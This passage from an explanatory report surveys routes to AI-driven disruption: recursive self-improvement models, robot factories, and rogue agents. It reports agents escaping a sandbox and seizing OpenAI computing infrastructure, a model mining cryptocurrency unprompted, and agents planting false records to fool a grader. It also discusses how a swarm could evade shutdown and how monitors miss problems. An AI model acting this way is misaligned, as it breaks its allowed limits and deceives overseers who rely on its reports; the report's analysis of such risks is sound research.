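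Self-replication also requires computers or money, and models have occasionally tried to get both without being instructed to. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an Alibaba model built for agents, reported that the model had tried to mine cryptocurrency, according to the Hindustan Times.

### Loss of control or poor security

Stuart Russell argues that these events were a loss of control, mostly because the agents went on from Hugging Face to take over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing and could not have steered them. The company called the incident a "warning shot". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no language model had previously shown so much autonomy in a cyber operation.

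Others blame the companies. Forrester criticises OpenAI for relying on the sandbox to contain models while pushing them to overcome obstacles. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, sees a commercial motive in how OpenAI presents such events. He says in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

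Poor security explains most of the break-ins during Irregular's tests. For example, Anthropic's models were told to break into a fictional target. Because somebody had left the internet connected, they carried out roughly the attack the test asked for, but on the wrong computers.

The Hugging Face incident differs because the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for similar cheating.

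Better safeguards would still have helped. OpenAI estimates that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. If that applied equally to all of the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Those seven might be enough to start trouble, since a single agent set up the message board that the others joined.

If the main cause is careless testing, incidents should become rarer as companies repair their sandboxes. But if models keep learning to cheat in training, new kinds of incidents should appear as old ones disappear. November's email scripts fit the second forecast slightly better, because OpenAI suspects but isn't sure that they resulted from training meant to protect the model against prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in text an agent reads.

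### Amodei's botnet forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a much more alarming conclusion in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm that misbehaved in similar ways might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a common controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

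For this to happen, the swarm would need somewhere to run. It could stay on its developer's computers and control the botnet from there, as the agents did with Hugging Face's servers. It would then need little memory on each hijacked machine, but the developer could shut down the models and leave the botnet without a planner. To survive a shutdown, the swarm would have to run its models elsewhere, using either stolen weights or an open-weight model. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. With the usual lag of 3 to 12 months, one as capable as the July agents would appear between October 2026 and July 2027. The lag could be longer here because OpenAI never released its research model.

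The swarm would also need to get into very different kinds of computers, and a single flaw gives access only to the machines that have it. The experts cited by IBTimes UK doubt the forecast partly because the internet is fragmented. The July agents found several previously unknown flaws within days, which is good evidence for Amodei's forecast. But some of them had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy, and a swarm on hijacked hardware would probably have much less.

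To become enormous, the botnet would have to keep growing faster than defenders could remove it. Speed is probably not the obstacle if it could double every few days, as Anthropic expects of copies on household devices. But defenders would notice long before it reached that size. They would try to repair the flaws, and internet providers could cut off infected machines. For Amodei's forecast to come true, these efforts would have to fail almost everywhere.

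Finally, something would have to make the swarm spread. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and controlling millions of televisions would not have helped them. But a criminal or a government could instruct agents to spread, so this condition is easier to meet than the July case suggests.

A persistent botnet run by AI seems plausible within Amodei's timeframe, but control of the entire internet does not. Such a botnet would still matter to which disruption comes first. One unauthorised copy at large is enough to cause a serious event, and a botnet that disabled a few widely used providers could disrupt banks and airlines without taking over anything else.

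### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase suffered disruptions in November. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. He also said that he was 98 percent certain the disruptions were not cyberattacks and that they were unrelated.

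The causes were ordinary, according to IBTimes UK. The FAA had trouble with a router installation, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI activity.

Several failures in one month can look like a pattern even when they are independent. If the United States averaged two such outages a month (an invented figure), chance alone would produce four or more in about one month in seven. People who already fear escaped AI are likely to suspect it each time.

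The opposite mistake is also possible. AI agents did cause the failure of OpenAI's download server on July 4, but the company treated it as a contained security problem and restarted the tests three days later. Identifying the cause of a failure would be harder if agents falsified the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents' records contained false entries that agents had created deliberately. These were small, obvious attempts to fool the automatic grader, but the same method could mislead a human investigator.

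An accurate record of an incident may still not identify the agents' developer. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, found that agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9, but it could not confidently say that the agents were OpenAI's. It reported the attempts to the Canadian government on September 28, four months after the first one. With similar delays, incidents from late November and December 2026 may not become public until spring 2027.

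## AI that speeds up AI research

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed skill and persistence, but they did no original research, which the self-improvement route requires. Companies have a strong reason to build AI systems that can do it, because very few people do AI research at the highest level. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI system as good at research as these people could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

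### How the loop works

AI does research that improves AI software, and the better software then does more research on the same computers. Software here includes training methods, training data and techniques for using a finished model. This loop could in principle be fast because it needs no new chips or buildings.

Economists already had an equation for research in general, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its usual form it is

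d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *L*^λ

*A* is the level of the software. Doubling *A* halves the computing power needed to reach the same capability. *L* is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

*L* grows only as fast as companies can hire while people do the research, but it grows with the software once AI does all of it. Setting *L* equal to *A* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the software's growth rate, *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. In the long run, *r* is the number of times the software doubles when research effort doubles once.

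If β is 1, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. That is about 13 percent less time at *r* = 1.2 and about 15 percent more at *r* = 0.8. The table starts with an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
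| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Real software would reach some limit first, but the equation still shows why people argue so much about whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

Progress could be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Replacing a few hundred researchers with a million copies of an equally good AI system would cause a large initial jump, and progress would slow down only afterwards.

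### Estimates of *r* and the shortage of computing power

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 percent. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The data are too poor to distinguish 1 from 1.2, so nobody knows which side of the threshold AI software is on.

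These estimates come from a period in which companies added researchers and computers together. After automation, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips. That would be a problem because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products.

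The equation can include this shortage. Suppose research effort is *A*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*), where *E* is the computing power for experiments and *a* is the weight of the researchers' own work. If *E* stays fixed, the loop accelerates only if *a* × *r* exceeds 1. At *r* = 1.2, *a* would have to be above about 0.83. If *a* were 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers would increase research effort by only 41 percent, and progress would slow down.

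Better researchers could partly avoid the shortage of computing power by choosing more informative experiments or testing ideas on small models, and more efficient software reduces the computing power many experiments need. But some improvements help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that software progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale. In the extreme case, better methods would soon stop helping unless companies also used more computing power to train their models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but it was inconclusive, so this objection is strong but unproven.

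AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on a process AI can improve and half on one it can't. Even if AI improved the first process until it needed no computing power, the run would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary spurts of this kind, since AI is likely to do best where a computer can check the answer with little computation.

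### Software, chip technology and chip production

Even if the software loop is too weak, AI could speed up its own development through hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. Their estimates of the chance of acceleration assume AI has fully automated the work and exclude obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration, together with the loops above | Room for improvement in effective computing power |
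|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to put them into production and make enough of them | About 75% | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with robots | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

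The last column is extremely speculative, but it suggests that physical limits are unlikely to stop the loops early.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to begin in the order shown in the table. AI companies can collect data on everything their own researchers do, but much of the knowledge needed to design chips belongs to specialists at other companies, and testing a chip takes physical experiments. Chip production also needs robots that can do a very wide range of tasks. An acceleration that depended on chips would therefore be slower than one based on software and easier for outsiders to notice.

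The delays limit how fast each loop can go, however many copies a company runs. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay to a similar model and finds the same kind of threshold. He calculates a reproduction number for improvements, which equals *r* in the simple equation above. A small gain comes back at most *r* times as large after one development cycle. With *r* at 1.2 and a three-month cycle, the gain would take at least 11 months to double. Faster development cycles would shorten that time, but adding chips would not.

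### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of it under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

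The rise since February is too large to be measurement error, but the exact figure of 26 percent is less certain. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. An error in how the models distinguish leading from collaborating could change that figure considerably.

OpenAI said on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities.

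Open-ended research is harder, partly because somebody has to recognise which results matter. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues review is mixed. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. But in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both research taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts is a small sample, but it is better evidence about research ability than a count of lines of code. In developers' own tests, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours to solve them, but usually fail at complex debugging.

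Evidence also suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models have to reproduce published research from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one, because the answer is already known.

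In June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. He argued in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that better AI will need new ideas as well as better code. This is a reasonable reply to claims that AI is about to replace researchers, but a weaker one to the claim that AI makes human researchers faster. Only measurements of the pace of progress can test that second claim.

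### How much faster research has become

The share of research that AI leads, like the share of code it writes, is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude instantly did the 26 percent it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would still take 74 percent of the time, making it only 35 percent faster. A larger speed-up would have to come from work that people and AI do together. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That share meets the severity table's early sign.

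Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. But in a METR experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025, AI slowed them down. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and pointed out that research could speed up a lot before AI automated all of it.

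In September, Anthropic found that no twofold acceleration had been sustained. METR published an outside estimate on November 5, after working with the company from August 12 to October 29. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models and data on computing power. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainty, METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research.

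The severity table counts a lasting doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI as a serious event. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That best estimate is slightly short of a doubling, though the range includes 2. The acceleration is at most about a year old, so it is too early to call it lasting. Anthropic's and METR's findings are compatible, and together they put the self-improvement route very close to a serious event in late 2026, at least at one company.

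This is the best evidence so far, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed confidential information, including most of what METR considered the most useful support for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what caused the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

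METR also gave two reasons its figure might be too high. The tasks in its index have answers that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 could also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot. By October, AI probably had sped up progress that much at Anthropic. According to METR, the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people and did not require autonomous AI researchers.

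### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI could double the speed of research without making it accelerate further. To find out whether the acceleration sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each AI improvement helps produce the next. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

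Their estimates imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point increased research effort by about 15 percent, those 4.5 points would nearly double research effort. With *r* at 1, that would be roughly enough to double software efficiency again, so the loop would sustain itself without more people or chips.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported, each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. A 4.5-point gain would then increase research effort by slightly less than half, and each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

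This conclusion depends heavily on *r*. At 9 percent per point, the loop would already sustain itself if *r* were about 1.8, well within the range that Davidson and colleagues give. But the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. If the true gain were twofold, *r* would have to be about 3.6, at the top of their range.

The 9 percent is also an average over a year and a half, and recent improvements may have helped more than early ones. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A 12-fold gain over the same 16 points would be about 17 percent per point, above the threshold. That figure is probably too high, because it uses the highest answers in an informal poll, the latest model was probably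 more than 16 points ahead, and research as a whole speeds up less than individual tasks.

A faster pace wouldn't prove that AI progress had become self-amplifying either. Burtsev shows that a company can make rapid progress by adding people and computers even if its improvements do not amplify each other. A self-amplifying loop can also start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress, in which case it would have begun long before anyone recognised it. He adds that companies learn from each other, so the industry as a whole could cross the threshold into self-amplification even if no single laboratory did.

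### Forecasts with dates

The forecasts in the table are about different events, so they can't simply be averaged.

| Source | Date | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Growth in effective computing power triples | 20% by 2029 |
| Superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) surveyed by METR | August 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 |
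| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI system trains its own successor without help | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with software efficiency. The first two forecasts are therefore about the speed of progress, and such an acceleration could happen while people still do important work. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026 was already 3, though on a different measure.

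Clark's event, an AI system training its successor alone, is close to the table's society-wide disruption because the system would have replaced the researchers at least once. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects the trend to accelerate if it changes at all. In Clark (2026), *Import AI 455*, he bases this partly on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to around 12 hours in 2026. Much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours, so he expects AI to take over more and more of it.

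This argument is convincing for individual tasks but less so for a whole project. A research project may consist of a hundred short tasks, but its success can depend on somebody noticing after the twentieth that the original idea was wrong. The weaknesses that Trehan and Chopra found suggest that AI still lacked this judgement at the start of 2026. Even so, a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 looks high but not unreasonable, given how much AI's share of the work at Anthropic rose in six months.

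OpenAI's date is a target, and companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets. The target also doesn't specify how much the automated researcher will do without supervision. A system could meet it by working for weeks under a person's direction, but that would not fulfil Clark's forecast.

### How faster research would disrupt society

Faster research at an AI laboratory could harm people outside it only indirectly, through what the research makes possible and how little time they have to respond.

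Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that the amount of research AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the models become ten times as efficient. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large by the end.

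Progress in most fields would not become 13 times as fast, because researchers still have to grow cells, build prototypes and run clinical trials. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development. Cunningham and colleagues go further and think it more likely that, at first, AI progress will accelerate only on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In that case, AI might solve famous mathematical problems and find software flaws very quickly while hospitals and factories changed little. This could still be dangerous, because an agent can easily tell whether it has broken into a computer.

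To show what a broad acceleration would mean, Forethought imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting to develop one, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Political leaders still need as much sleep and time to think as they did in reality. A government that takes two years to pass a law would face about 20 years' worth of new technology in the meantime.

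Some of that technology could be weapons, such as engineered diseases or swarms of drones, that arrive before any defence against them exists. The owner of the fastest AI could also gain a large advantage. If two laboratories are six months apart and progress becomes ten times as fast, the leader is ahead by what used to be five years of progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small lead in skill could become a large difference in power between companies or countries.

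The speed would also make it harder to notice when an AI system pursues the wrong goals. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026. Automatic monitors check every action and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but people see only about 50 of them. People are unlikely to find a problem that the monitors miss, and the faulty system may already be helping to build its successor.

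Political opposition could slow this down. Local resistance led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Fewer data centres would mean fewer experiments and less money from customers. But a laboratory that had already improved its software could continue on the computers it owns, at least until a shortage of computing power stopped it. Outsiders would see few physical signs of this, whereas an acceleration that depended on new chip factories would require years of visible construction.

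## Factories in which robots build robots

Physical production is harder to speed up than software because people have to build every extra machine and usually operate it too. If robots could do both jobs, factories could supply their own workers. The result would be an industrial explosion, in which output grows as fast as the factories and robots can reproduce.

### Three stages and where the numbers come from

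Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. Most of its numbers are guesses about orders of magnitude.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera lets an AI system watch the job and give advice, while other systems plan the work of the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

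- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better management triples output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones.
- The number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

The product is 12, which the paper rounds to about tenfold. The gains probably overlap, since some firms are unusually productive partly because they employ unusually good workers. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials, so tenfold looks too high for the first few years.

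In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A group of factories makes the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the robots that run the machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long such a system would take to double.

One way to estimate how quickly robot factories could double is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. This leaves out wages, but robots can work through the night, which should more than compensate. Good AI management might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

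The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But the builders would soon run out of factory space, and building new factories quickly is expensive, which lengthens the time to one to two years. Free AI labour for design and management shortens it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less. They also conclude at one point that early doublings would probably take "a few years", so one year is at the fast end of their range.

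The number of robots would double faster as robots became cheaper to make. One estimate is that it would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. Davidson and Hadshar infer from this that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, though they admit that flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Flies also eat food made by other organisms, whereas the machines would have to start from ore and sunlight, so this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

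### Binder's estimate from what industries buy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. The most recent detailed US tables cover 2017.

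A made-up economy with only one product shows how the calculation works. Its growth rate when it reinvests everything is

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *δ*

Here *k* is the value of the buildings and machines needed to produce $1 of output a year, *a* is the value of the materials and energy used up to make that output, and *δ* is the share of the buildings and machines that wears out each year. If *k* is $1, *a* is $0.30 and *δ* is 0.1, the growth rate is 0.6 a year. At that rate, output doubles every 0.693/0.6 years, or about 14 months.

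Binder looks for the mix of about 400 industries in which they all grow at the same rate and nothing goes to waste. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the maximum growth rate. If labour is free, that rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

The actual US economy grows far more slowly because it is limited by the number of workers, and extra factories would have none. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robot workers would remove that limit, and faster growth would then require no new inventions.

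Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a more technical series, adds obstacles one at a time. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times. Each row includes the obstacles in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
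| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and installation take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row is the most realistic for a society that wants to enjoy some of its new wealth. Doubling every year is close to the fastest that current production methods allow, though *The AI Industrial Explosion* later estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if engineers redesign those methods for robots.

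It would also take years to reach these rates, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output but would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses energy production as a stand-in for the size of the economy. In his most plausible cases, energy production first doubles four to five years after full automation. With half of output reinvested and a construction delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

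Binder's estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both estimates use US data on how much value physical capital produces. If those data are misleading for an economy of robots, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### From 5 million robots to 1 billion

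Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Reaching 1 billion would take a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Worldwide growth of 9 percent in 2025 | 61 years |
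| 6 years | The recent doubling cited by Davidson and Hadshar | 46 years |
| 3 years | China from 2021 to 2024 | 23 years |
| 1 year | Estimates for autonomous factories | 7.6 years |

China's figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The growth of China's robot stock has since slowed. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, which would have increased its stock by at most 17 percent even if it had scrapped none. At that rate, the stock would take more than four years to double.

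None of the observed rates is close to one year. The estimates could still be right, because they describe what would happen after robots replaced human workers. But the gap means that an industrial explosion would show up as an obvious break in the statistics. The federation doesn't expect one soon. It forecasts that installations will grow about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

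### What robots were doing in late 2026

The total of 5 million is a poor measure of how many human workers robots could replace. The federation counts any reprogrammable arm that moves along at least three axes, and many of these arms repeat a fixed sequence of movements. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 400,000 because some of the new robots replaced old ones.

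The number of robots outside factories is growing faster. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24 percent, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). These robots mostly do one kind of job each, such as moving goods around a warehouse.

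Humanoid robots could in principle do many jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace, but very few do paid work. The federation's first count found about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. Bank of America expects 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2026 forecast would require a 13-fold rise in one year, and even if it comes true, the robots shipped may still be used in laboratories. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus will be hard to mass-produce because almost all of its parts are new and have no supply chain.

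Robots have helped build other robots for much longer. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has run a plant where robots make robots since 2001, and says it can operate unsupervised for up to 30 days. That arguably meets the severity table's standard for a serious event, which is plants that run without line workers. However, the method works for a narrow range of products designed for automatic production. People still set up and repair the machines, and other companies supply the steel, chips and electronics. In ordinary factories, people also do much of the final assembly, especially fitting cables and other flexible parts. Across industry as a whole, this route is still at the early sign stage.

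### Energy and mining

An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the payback time of each industry the economy depends on limits how fast the economy can grow. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand, because power stations need a lot of equipment and the economy already devotes a large share of its output to them.

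Oil would run short first. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. For factories running around the clock on solar power with four hours of battery storage, he finds a doubling time of about 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years for fossil fuels at today's costs. In comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. Limits on energy supply would therefore slow the explosion considerably, but they don't seem to prevent it.

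Metals would slow growth only slightly, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Together with more expensive iron and other ores, that would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of materials have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes. That history is limited evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because engineers would have months to find substitutes instead of the decades they had when economies grew by a few percent a year.

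### Chips, permits and the people who remain

Every robot needs computing power. Binder assumes that one server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers. That is roughly $3,300 per worker, which is little next to a $30,000 robot. But this figure depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If the requirement were 100 times higher, the computers would cost about $330,000 per worker. When Binder tested a case in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's hours rose from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

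Chip production may be a bigger problem than money, since chip plants take years to build and use some of the most complicated machinery in existence. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chips could plausibly become the bottleneck, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs and that builders could make up for long delays by expanding production more. He also conceded that he had not investigated chips in detail and that the problem might not be visible in his tables because chips are counted within a larger industry. This is the most important gap in his estimate, because a missing chip can leave an otherwise finished robot useless.

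Permit requirements could delay or prevent construction. In Binder's model, an average delay of two years before new buildings and other structures come into use lengthens the doubling time only from 0.9 to 1.4 years, if equipment arrives without delay. A ban would slow growth more, but Binder argues that factories would move to another state or country, and that governments that refused them would fall behind those that accepted them. China would be an obvious candidate to accept them, since its plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases*. Binder's argument is convincing for assembly plants but less so for advanced chips, because only a few countries make the chips or the machines that produce them, and those countries could block everyone else if they cooperated.

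Some tasks might resist automation altogether. Suppose people still have to do one task in 20. Binder points out that the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so output could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before workers ran out. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If it requires ten years of training, the shortage would come much earlier.

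Demand for goods could also run out before materials do. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Growth beyond that would probably depend on rivalry between countries or companies, such as an arms race, which has no natural limit.

### Learning from physical trials

These estimates exclude the time needed to develop robots and AI that can do the work, which is the hardest part, because Binder assumes that researchers have already done it. A robot can practise in simulation, but somebody has to test the result with real parts, which takes time.

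Suppose a factory will accept a robot only if it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. To be 95 percent confident of that, testers need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes ten minutes, ten robots working day and night need about seven months, and a thousand need two days. Whenever engineers change the design, they may have to start again. Carmakers with a handful of humanoids per plant are closer to the ten-robot case, which helps explain why companies buy robots only to collect data.

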